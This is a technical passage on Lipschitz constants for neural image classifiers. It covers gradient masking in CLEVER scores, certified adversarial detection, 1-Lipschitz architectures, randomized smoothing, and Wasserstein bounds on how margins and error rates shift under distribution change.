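CLEVER can also fail when a network's gradients are uninformative. Goodfellow (2018) illustrated this in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* by rounding each input entry up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing the input to a network. The predictions hardly change, but the rounded values are constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every input.

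In the running network, rounding changes (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.502), and the margin drops from 1.5 to 1.498. All the sampled gradients are zero, so CLEVER returns its maximum score of 5, even though the true distance to the boundary is still about 0.67.

CLEVER is meant for Lipschitz functions, but rounding has jumps, so Goodfellow made the function Lipschitz by replacing each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step, its slope is 1/δ. As δ shrinks, the true Lipschitz constant grows, but the chance of sampling a nonzero slope falls.

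Gradient masking can also happen by accident. A sigmoid with output s has slope s(1 − s), and 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1 for inputs above about 17. The computed slope of sigmoid(1000x) is therefore zero from x = 0.02 upwards, although the slope at x = 0 is 250. Goodfellow argued that someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished, because the score only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one.

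In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is for designers who know how their network processes an input. They use logits, which avoids the flat parts of softmax, and they sample many points, so some are likely to lie outside a small masked region. They run a step such as rounding normally in the forward pass but treat its slope as 1 in the backward pass. In our example, this restores the gradient (2, −1) and the score of 0.67.

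They tested the substitution on 100 images with DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier. Against the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after reducing each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. The masking steps no longer raised the score, and all three averages were below the average attack size of 0.206.

The reply covers masking steps that the designer knows about, but not narrow ramps hidden in the weights or unnoticed numerical saturation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric that would reveal it without a new attack for each network. A simple check compares the gradient norm with the margin's slope over a short but visible move. In the rounded network, the gradient norm at (1, 0.5) is 0, but moving to (0.9, 0.55) changes the margin by 2.21 per unit of distance.

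Weng and colleagues also proposed a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. Let m be the margin, b the gradient norm at the input, and H the largest spectral norm within distance R of the matrix of second derivatives. The margin stays nonnegative within a distance of

(−b + √(b² + 2Hm)) / H, or R if that is smaller.

Here b is exact and only H has to be estimated by sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the rival class was the runner-up, but for only 24% when it was chosen at random. The formula is unreliable on ReLU networks because their sampled second derivatives are zero. For example, at (−0.1, 1) the network in the running example scores class 2 higher by 1, with gradient norm 1. As H approaches zero, the formula gives a radius of 1, but the nearest tie between classes is only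 0.54 away.

### What a quantile supports

A single unusual input can determine the maximum gradient norm, so a high quantile is more stable from one sample to the next. TRACE, a framework for bounding how a model's error changes when its input distribution shifts, uses the 0.99 quantile as its estimate. But a Lipschitz bound depends on how large the gradient norm can get, and a quantile doesn't limit the values above it.

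The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in the sampled distribution of gradient norms. For n independent inputs, the probability that the sampled and true cumulative distributions differ by more than ε anywhere is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.0136 at 95% confidence, so at least 0.99 − 0.0136, or 97.6%, of inputs from the same distribution have a gradient norm no larger than the sampled 0.99 quantile.

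This inequality covers every quantile at once, which makes it conservative for high quantiles. For one such quantile chosen in advance, the binomial distribution gives an error in rank of only about 0.002. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of the distribution lies above the largest gradient norm among 10,000 sampled inputs.

All these statements bound the share of inputs whose gradient norms exceed the reported value, but not how large those norms can be. Suppose 995 of 1,000 sampled inputs to the network in the running example have negative x1. Their gradient norms are 0 or 1, and the other five have norms of 2 or 2.24. The 0.99 quantile is therefore at most 1. If we replaced the weight 2 in W1 with 2,000, the five largest norms would rise to about 2,000, but the 0.99 quantile would stay the same.

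A shift can make these rare slopes common. If an input moves from (−0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1), the margin rises from −1 to 2 and the prediction changes. A constant of 1 would allow a change of at most 2 over this distance, but the actual change is 3. Once most inputs have positive x1, most slopes are 2 or more, so the old quantile is too low for most of the data.

Even if the distribution does not shift, the slope at one input does not bound how much the margin can change over a longer move. Bounding that change requires the slopes along the path from the old input to the new one, and the path can cross regions that contain no data. The inequality also requires independent samples, so 10,000 consecutive video frames provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate photographs.

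### Detecting attacks with local estimates

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses margins and slopes to reject suspicious inputs instead of guaranteeing predictions. If an attacker changes a clean input's class by moving it at most ε, the margin between the old and new classes must fall to zero and then grow in favor of the new class. With a Lipschitz constant L for the whole logit vector, the clean and attacked margins can add up to at most √2·L·ε. The clean margin is unknown but not negative, so the attacked margin is also at most √2·L·ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin up to this bound therefore rejects every successful attack of size at most ε.

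However, it also rejects clean inputs near the boundary. In the running network with ε = 0.25, the exact logit-vector constant gives a threshold of 6.85 × 0.25 ≈ 1.71, which rejects the clean input (1, 0.5) because its margin is only 1.5. The margin's own constant, √5, gives an equally valid threshold of √5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.56, which accepts this input.

Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to SortNet, an architecture from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* with a known Lipschitz constant. At ε = 0.5 it rejected 58.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 86% for a detector that rejects any image whose certified radius is below ε. (Their discussion gives 35–41%, but their results table lists those rates for the uncertified versions.) With the same L and the same factor, the two rules are algebraically the same, so the lower rejection rate must come from a different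 constant or factor. SortNet's original guarantee is an infinity-norm constant of 1, which limits each logit separately, so the factor for a margin is 2. The claim of full certification depends on the smaller factor of √2, which is valid only if the whole logit vector has a Euclidean constant of 1.

For ordinary networks, where no useful L is available, they estimate one for each input z:

1. Run a ten-step attack from z, staying within distance ε, to find a nearby input z′ with a low margin for the predicted class.
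2. Divide the drop in the margin, q(z) − q(z′), by √2·ε to get the estimate L′.
3. Reject z if q(z) + q(z′) is at most √2·L′·ε.

The estimate cancels out of this test. Since √2·L′·ε equals q(z) − q(z′), the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector rejects z exactly when the ten-step attack changes its class. This explains why the detector catches most attacks, since a small perturbation can usually return an attacked image to its original class. But the detector depends on its own ten-step attack finding that class, which masked gradients could prevent.

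A second version also climbs from z to a nearby point with a high margin, called the local centroid, and measures the slope between that point and z′. It rejects z if the centroid is further away than expected for a clean input, given the estimated slope.

| Network and data | ε | Method | Attacks rejected | Clean inputs rejected | Attacks certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Attack only | 100% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
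| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Attack only | 100% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | Attack only | 99.5% | 9.0% | 20.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | With centroid | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | With centroid | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. A²D, an earlier detector without certificates, rejected 89.5% of attacks and 11.2% of clean inputs on the same task. Training the CIFAR-10 network on attacked images lowered the centroid version's false rejection rate at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.

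In the last column, an attack counts as certified if the detector rejects it and L′ is at least L*, the smallest constant that fits the relevant pair of inputs. For the first version, this pair is the clean image and its attacked copy. Rejections with L′ below L* are purely empirical. Computing L* requires the clean image, which is not available to a deployed detector, so the certified share can be measured only in tests and gives no assurance about a particular new input.

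The certified share also changes with the attack. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that maximizes the wrong class's margin. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the first detector still rejected every successful attack, but the certified share fell from 76.4% to 9.0%. Running several searches and keeping the largest slope raised the certified share to 98.0%. The extra searches also raised the false rejection rate by 2 percentage points on the ordinary attacks at the same radius. On ImageNet, up to 2.8% of attempts fooled both the classifier and the first detector, and up to 0.9% fooled both the classifier and the centroid version.

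### Choosing an estimate

Gradient norms grow with the scale of the logits, so models should be ranked by the margin divided by the gradient-norm estimate, using the same inputs and sampling settings for every model.

| Estimate | For a guarantee | For ranking models | As a warning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from the weights | Suitable | Poor, because some networks' bounds are much looser than others' | Poor, because a large bound may only be loose |
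| Sampled maximum or gradient ascent | Unsuitable | Usable with equal search effort | Good: a single slope above a claimed constant disproves the claim |
| 0.99 quantile | Unsuitable; it limits only the share of steep inputs | Good for typical inputs from one distribution | Good: a rise on new inputs shows that they reach steeper regions |
| CLEVER | Unsuitable | Usable alongside attacks, after a check for masked gradients | Limited: a low score is a reason to investigate, but a high one is no reassurance |
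| Attack-based local slope | Unsuitable without a proven upper bound | Poor, because it depends on the attack and ε | Good for flagging inputs close to a boundary |

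## Networks trained to have a small, known constant

Networks trained in the ordinary way usually have tiny certified radii, even when we bound their Lipschitz constants well. Brau and colleagues compare one such network, ResNet-56, with a network trained to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, using a single CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but moving the image about 0.07 in the worst direction reduces the margin to zero. The margin's constant is therefore at least 10.2/0.07 ≈ 146, and no valid method can certify a radius above 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. Because its logit vector is 1-Lipschitz, its margin has a constant of at most √2, so a margin of only 0.34 is enough to certify that radius.

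To get larger radii, we need to limit the Lipschitz constant during training, so that the optimiser can search for weights that produce large margins within the limit. Scaling down a trained network's logits does not enlarge the radii, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the constant.

The limit should also be tight. If every layer preserves lengths, the product of the layers' constants doesn't overestimate the network's constant. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths because all their singular values are 1. ReLU doesn't, since it maps every negative value to 0 and so erases the differences between them. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use MaxMin, which sorts the hidden values in pairs, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 3).

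### Penalties

The simplest approach is to add a penalty to the training loss for weight matrices that are far from orthogonal. *Parseval Networks* used (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where the bars denote the Frobenius norm and β sets the penalty's strength. Brau and colleagues show that with β and the learning rate both equal to 1/2, a gradient step on this penalty alone replaces W with

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

One way to keep a network's Lipschitz constant small is to follow each training update with one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm, an established method for making a matrix orthogonal. The step changes each singular value s of a weight matrix to s(3 − s²)/2, so repeated steps take 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But each update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and running the algorithm to convergence every time would take too much compute. The matrices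 end up only nearly orthogonal, so a certificate still needs an upper bound on their actual norms.

### Layers that satisfy the limit by construction

A second approach lets the optimiser adjust an unrestricted matrix P and computes the layer's weights from P with a formula that always gives a spectral norm of at most 1. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, use the following formula:

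1. Compute M = PᵀP.
2. For each row i of M, add up the absolute values of the entries to get s_i.
3. Divide column i of P by √s_i, or set the column to zero if s_i is zero. The result is the weight matrix W.

To see why this works, let v be any vector of length 1 and let w_i = v_i/√s_i. The squared length of Wv is the sum of M_ij·w_i·w_j over all i and j. Since 2|w_i·w_j| is at most w_i² + w_j², this sum is at most the sum of s_i·w_i². That equals the sum of v_i², which is 1.

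For W1 = diag(2, 1), M is diag(4, 1), so we divide the columns by 2 and 1 and get the identity matrix. Dividing the whole matrix by its spectral norm would give diag(1, 0.5), which shrinks the second input unnecessarily. For W2, M is [[5, 4], [4, 5]] and both rows add up to 9, so we divide both columns by 3 and get a matrix with spectral norm exactly 1.

The formula has to be applied during training because applying it afterwards can change predictions. With the new matrices, the margin of the network in our running example is (ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2))/3. At (1, 1.5), the margin changes from 0.5 to −0.17, so the prediction switches from class 1 to class 2.

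The norm can also fall below 1. If P has three columns of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, W has norm √0.75 ≈ 0.87. Ten layers with this norm could pass on at most 24% of a change, but the certificate would still be calculated as if they could pass on all of it. Prach and Lampert explain that training favours nearly orthogonal columns because they allow a wider range of outputs, which makes the data easier to fit.

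Other formulas give exactly orthogonal matrices. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses every direction spanned by V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. For example, V = (1, −1) gives the matrix that swaps two coordinates. For convolutions, they apply the formula separately at each frequency of the Fourier transform. The formula needs no iterative approximation, which matters because approximations can break the limit. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, an earlier orthogonal layer, could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic.

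### Optimisers that stay on orthogonal matrices

A third approach starts with an orthogonal matrix and allows only updates that keep it orthogonal. Ordinary gradient descent adds a small matrix to the weights, which breaks orthogonality. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies the weights by exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A). This makes exp(A) orthogonal. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation, so each training step turns the weights slightly without stretching them.

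Matrix exponentials take a lot of compute, but training steps are small, so Hu and colleagues replace exp(A) with the first few terms of its power series, such as I + A + A²/2. With this approximation, a rotation by 0.03 radians also stretches vectors by one part in 10 million, and the error accumulates to 0.1% over 10,000 such steps in the same plane. To correct it, they reset every singular value to 1 after each pass through the training data.

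This optimiser works on square matrices, not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt mixes information between neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one pixel sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution acts on each channel separately, uses circular padding and preserves all distances, its kernel must have a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the channel and possibly flip its sign.

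### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with constant 1 can still have margins close to zero, so the training loss must reward larger ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this by adding a fixed amount to the logits of the wrong classes. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo, which adds an extra class meaning "not certified at radius ε". The logit of this class is the runner-up's logit plus the most the margin could fall within distance ε. If the extra class has the highest logit, the input is not certified.

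At (1, 0.5) the running network's logits are 4.5 and 3, and the margin's constant is √5. For ε = 0.5, the extra logit is 3 + 0.5·√5 ≈ 4.12, so class 1 still has the largest logit and the input is certified. For ε = 0.8, the extra logit is about 4.79, so the network predicts the extra class instead. The prediction switches at ε ≈ 0.67, the certified radius computed earlier. With several rival classes, each margin has its own constant, and the extra logit is the largest sum of a rival's logit and ε times the constant for its margin.

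Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one. If class 1 is correct and ε = 0.5, adding the extra class lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.82 to 0.52 and raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.64. The optimiser can reduce this loss by increasing the margin or, if the constant is not fixed, by reducing the constant. The certificates are sound only if the computed constant is sound, and researchers later found flaws in GloRo's reference code that produced false certificates.

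With a certification radius of ε/2, GloRo also guarantees that two inputs within ε of each other cannot receive different certified classes. If they did, their midpoint, which is within ε/2 of each input, would have to belong to both classes.

Training for a large margin on every input can put too much weight on easy ones. Lai and colleagues multiply the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the true class after subtracting a fixed amount from its logit. Inputs that already have a large margin therefore contribute little to the loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284.

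### Certified accuracy and its cost

These results are for BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from their reflection layers, and LipNeXt. All radii are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of the standard radius, 36/255 (about 0.14), spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by only 0.65 of one step on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files.

| Network | Training data | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
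|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 68 million | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 68 million | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | ImageNet and generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
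| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The last two rows show part of the drop in ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for each radius, and the one for radius 1 has 16 percentage points less ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. BRONet's ordinary accuracy without generated images is 11.6 points below that 93.2%. This difference is only a rough measure of the drop, because the networks differ.

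Larger models help less than they may appear to in the table. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but beats the version trained with generated images by only half a percentage point of certified accuracy, although LipNeXt was trained without them. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset.

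The method of limiting the constant also makes little difference. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of convolutional layer in one architecture, with the same loss and generated images. Some kinds needed so much memory that they had to use fewer layers. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the version that relied on a penalty reached 78.1%.

### Does the limit restrict what a network can represent?

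Requiring a classifier to be 1-Lipschitz limits how steep its scores can be, but not how complicated its decision boundary can be. Dividing the logits of any network with constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) respond to the common objection that Lipschitz networks have "representational limitations" that keep them from performing well on harder problems. They reply that this confuses classification with regression, where the constraint does prevent a network from fitting some functions, such as 3x. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

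A network whose weight matrices are limited to norm 1 may not be able to represent every function with Lipschitz constant 1. For example, |x| has constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both weight matrices have norm √2. Scaling them down to norm 1 gives |x|/2. A network with the MaxMin activation, which sorts pairs of inputs, can compute |x| with both matrices at norm 1. It sorts x/√2 and −x/√2, then divides their difference by √2.

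Brau and colleagues describe two general results:

- Anil and others proved that networks with GroupSort, a generalisation of MaxMin that sorts larger groups, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof limits the infinity norms of the layers, so it does not transfer directly to the Euclidean case.
- Murari and others proved the same for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. The shortcut around each block preserves changes that ReLU would discard. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|.

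Both results apply to a single output, which is enough for two classes. Brau and colleagues know of no such general result for several outputs. Neither result guarantees that training will find the approximation.

Lai and colleagues object more specifically that a small constant prevents the network from having large margins on all the training data at once. Their argument bounds the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, by L/τ times the average length of the inputs, where τ sets the size of the desired margin. This bound is vacuous for ordinary images. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so with L = τ = 1 the bound is about 28, but the complexity of their loss cannot exceed 1.

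Experiments suggest that limited capacity is not the main obstacle to certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network without data augmentation to almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at radius 1, but it did much worse on test images. Prach's thesis, *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (2025), reports that a more expressive activation function barely improved robust performance.

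### The need for more data

Prach and Lampert argue that robust classifiers mainly lack training data. They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the total compute equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points.

The gains cannot continue at this rate, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Prach and Lampert found that the trend extended to larger datasets with generated images. However, BRONet gained only 7.7 points from 4 million generated images, which doubled the size of CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set more than six times.

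An artificial task shows why robustness can need more data. Each input has 20 entries equal to 1 or −1, plus one tiny entry whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny entry, but a tiny change to the input erases it, so a robust classifier must learn the label from the other 20 entries. If the rule connecting those entries to the label is arbitrary, the classifier has to learn a table with 2^20 (about a million) rows. Prach and Lampert prove that for any dataset size, there are tasks like this where a perfect robust classifier exists but no learning algorithm does much better than guessing on average.

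CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most. Only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. Robust classifiers can make little use of such faint patterns.

### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz method

Randomized smoothing produces a known constant without restricting the layers. It starts with any base model f that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if it predicts "cat" and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score p(x) is the average of f when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every entry of x. The probit function, Ψ⁻¹, converts p(x) to the point on a standard normal curve with that much probability below it, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Brau and colleagues explain, using a lemma by Salman and others, that Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz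 constant at most 1/σ for any base model.

Among all base models with the same smoothed score at x, the smoothed score changes fastest at x when the base model jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. If x is inside the region with score 1, at distance a from the boundary, then p(x) = Ψ(a/σ). The probit of p(x) is a/σ, which has slope exactly 1/σ in a.

For the top two classes, with smoothed scores pA and pB, each probit can change at a rate of 1/σ, so the gap between them can close at 2/σ. The certified radius is therefore

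(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(pA) − Ψ⁻¹(pB)).

Suppose we smooth the running network's predictions at (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.25. The nearest boundary is 0.67 away and almost flat on the scale of the noise, so about 99.6% of the noisy copies fall in class 1. The probits are about 2.68 and −2.68, which gives a radius of 0.67. This matches the true distance to the boundary, and we found it without using the network's weights or its Lipschitz constant.

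We have to estimate pA from a finite number of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all receive the same class, we can say with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. The same result with 100,000 copies would give a radius of only 0.95. More noise increases the radius for the same class counts but also hides detail that the base model uses. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base model. Smoothing can also help to bound accuracy under a distribution shift, but Prach notes that it often takes thousands of runs to classify one input. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run and gives a certificate with no sampling error.

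## From a shift in inputs to a bound on scores and error rates

A certified radius applies to one input at a time. When the input distribution shifts from P to Q, the same Lipschitz constant limits how far the distribution of margins can move. A bound on the change in the average margin follows almost immediately. Bounding the change in the share of inputs whose margin is below a threshold, such as the error rate, requires more information about the margins or the shift.

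Here m(x) is the margin of one fixed class over its highest-scoring rival, so m ≤ 0 means the classifier picks another class or there is a tie. Since m is the smallest of the margins over each rival, it changes no faster than the steepest of them, and its Lipschitz constant L is at most the largest of their constants. We write P(m ≤ t) for the share of inputs from P with a margin of at most t, and P_m and Q_m for the distributions of m(x) when x is drawn from P and Q.

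### The proof by pairing inputs

A transport plan, or coupling, is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x has distribution P and y has distribution Q. It records where each piece of probability mass starts and ends.

1. Take the plan with the smallest average distance. The average of ‖x − y‖ over its pairs is W1(P, Q).
2. Replace both inputs in every pair with their margins. The pairs (m(x), m(y)) form a plan that turns P_m into Q_m.
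3. Since |m(x) − m(y)| is at most L‖x − y‖ for every pair, the average distance in the new plan is at most L·W1(P, Q).
4. The Wasserstein distance between the score distributions is the smallest average over all plans, so it cannot exceed the average for this one.

Therefore

W1(P_m, Q_m) ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, state this inequality for any Lipschitz function.

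In the slide from the first section, four equal blocks of inputs each moved one step, and in the throw a single block moved four steps. The distance between the old and new score distributions is 2 for the slide and 0.5 for the throw, and the bound is 2.24 for both. The two sides of the inequality are equal when every input moves in the margin's steepest direction through a region where the margin has slope L.

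### Averages, and the area between the cumulative curves

The mean margin changes by the average of m(y) − m(x), whose absolute value is at most the average of |m(y) − m(x)|. The mean margin can therefore change by at most L·W1(P, Q). No smaller multiple of W1(P, Q) bounds the change for every function with Lipschitz constant L, because W1(P, Q) is the largest difference in means that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce (Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality).

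*Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) uses the same bound for experiments that test a policy at some sites, such as schools, before it is introduced at others. If the policy's effect has Lipschitz constant L in the sites' characteristics, the squared bias of the estimate is at most L²·W1². When unrecorded characteristics also differ, their shift is added to W1 before squaring.

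The mean margin can stay the same even when the distribution of margins changes a lot. Suppose x1 is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and x2 is 1, as before, and the inputs at x1 = 1 and x1 = 4 move to 0 and 5. The margins change from 1, 3, 5 and 7 to −1, 3, 5 and 9, so a quarter of the inputs now fall in class 2. The mean is still 4, but the distance between the score distributions is 1, and the bound is 1.12.

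For two classes, the sigmoid turns the margin into the probability of class 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/4, so the mean probability can change by at most L·W1(P, Q)/4. With L = 2.24 and W1(P, Q) = 0.1, this bound is 5.6 percentage points. In the slide, the mean probability falls by 0.18, from 0.92 to 0.74, and the bound is 0.56.

The inequality also bounds the area between the cumulative curves P(m ≤ t) and Q(m ≤ t). For two scores u and v, |u − v| is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. The average of |u − v| over the pairs in a transport plan is therefore the integral, over all t, of the share of pairs that t separates. At each threshold, this share is at least the gap between the curves, because pairs that cross t in opposite directions cancel in the gap. If we pair the scores in order, all crossings at a given threshold go the same way, so the share equals the gap.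 The area between the curves is therefore exactly W1(P_m, Q_m), which is at most L·W1(P, Q).

Because the area between the curves is at most 0.224, the gap can exceed 21 percentage points only on a set of thresholds with total length at most 0.224/0.21 ≈ 1.07. The average gap over any interval of thresholds of width 2 is at most 0.224/2, or 11.2 points. But the area doesn't determine where the gap occurs, and the curves may differ most at the threshold of interest.

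### Why a rate at a threshold needs more

Suppose every input from P is (0.501, 1), where the margin of the network in the running example is 0.002, and every input from Q is (0.499, 1), where it is −0.002. Then W1(P, Q) is 0.002 and the mean margin falls by 0.004, but the share of inputs the network assigns to class 1 drops from 100% to zero.

The share of inputs whose margin m is below a threshold is the mean of a function that jumps from 1 to 0. Like a predicted class, this function has no Lipschitz constant. Replacing the jump with a steep sigmoid does not give a useful bound. If m has Lipschitz constant L, the sigmoid of m/0.01 has constant 25L. For L = 2.24 and W1(P, Q) = 0.1, this bounds the change in the sigmoid's mean by 5.59, but the mean lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot change by more than 1.

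We can get around this either by comparing Q at one threshold with P at a slightly different threshold, or by using the fact that few of P's margins lie close to the threshold.

### Comparing two thresholds

For any a above 0,

Q(m ≤ t) ≤ P(m ≤ t + a) + L·W1(P, Q)/a.

To prove this, take the best plan again and consider a pair (x, y) with m(y) ≤ t. Either m(x) is at most t + a, or the margin falls by more than a from x to y. The first case has probability at most P(m ≤ t + a). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean μ exceeds a with probability at most μ/a, since otherwise the values above a alone would push the mean above μ. The average change in the margin is at most L·W1(P, Q), so the second case has probability at most L·W1(P, Q)/a.

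Swapping P and Q gives the lower bound Q(m ≤ t) ≥ P(m ≤ t − a) − L·W1(P, Q)/a.

The inequality needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. Suppose P's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so none is below the threshold t = 0. With L = 2.24 and W1(P, Q) = 0.1, different values of a give these limits on Q(m ≤ 0):

| a | P(m ≤ a) | L·W1(P, Q)/a | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 44.7% | 49.7% |
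| 1 | 10% | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 14.9% | 29.9% |
| 3 | 30% | 7.5% | 37.5% |

Every row gives a valid limit, so we can keep the smallest, 29.9%. This is still higher than necessary, because the proof assumes that inputs with margins below a can cross the decision boundary without moving, and that the rest need to move only a distance a.

### When few margins lie near the threshold

Suppose P_m has a density of at most C, so an interval of margins of width b contains at most a share C·b of the inputs. Then

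|Q(m ≤ t) − P(m ≤ t)| ≤ √(2·C·L·W1(P, Q)).

The proof works out the least movement that can produce a given change in the rate:

1. Suppose the share at or below t rises by r. In any plan, at least a share r of the mass must start with a margin above t and finish at or below it.
2. The mass that crosses most cheaply starts just above t. Because the density is at most C, a share r cannot fit into an interval narrower than r/C.
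3. Even if it fills exactly that interval, its average distance to t is r/(2C). The crossing therefore contributes at least r · r/(2C) = r²/(2C) to the average distance between paired margins.
4. That average is at most L·W1(P, Q) for the best plan of the inputs. So r² is at most 2·C·L·W1(P, Q).

If the share falls instead, the same argument applies to margins just below t.

In *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, Gaunt and Li (2022) quote this square-root bound, for two distributions on a line, from an earlier survey. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. They also prove bounds for conditions on several scores at once, but leave the constants unspecified. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (2026) makes those constants explicit.

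If C = 0.1 and W1(P, Q) = 0.1, the rate can change by at most √0.0447, or 21 percentage points, with the running network's exact constant of 2.24. The logit vector's product bound gives a constant of 8.49 for the same margin, which raises the limit to 41 points. Because of the square root, a constant 3.8 times larger makes the limit only 1.9 times larger. For the same reason, lowering the limit requires a proportionally larger reduction in W1(P, Q). At L = 2.24, a limit of 5 points requires W1(P, Q) to be at most 0.0056.

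The network in the running example can reach the 21-point bound. Suppose P is uniform on the segment from (1.5, 3) to (5.5, 1), which follows the margin's steepest direction. The margin rises from 0 to 10 along the segment, so the margin's density is 0.1. To form Q, we move the 21.1% of inputs with the smallest margins, all below 2.11, to (1.5, 3), where the logits tie. These inputs move 0.47 on average, so W1(P, Q) = 0.211 × 0.47 ≈ 0.1. The share with m ≤ 0 rises from zero to 21.1%, the most the bound allows.

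For smoother changes, the bound can be far too high. Gaunt and Li give the example of a suitably scaled sum of n independent random quantities, which approaches the normal distribution as n grows. The Wasserstein distance to the normal and the largest gap between the curves both shrink like 1/√n, but the square-root bound guarantees only a rate of n^(−1/4) for the gap.

The product C·L does not depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes L ten times larger, but it also spreads out the margins, which makes C ten times smaller. The density C and the constant L therefore need to be measured at the same logit scale.

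#### Where the density matters

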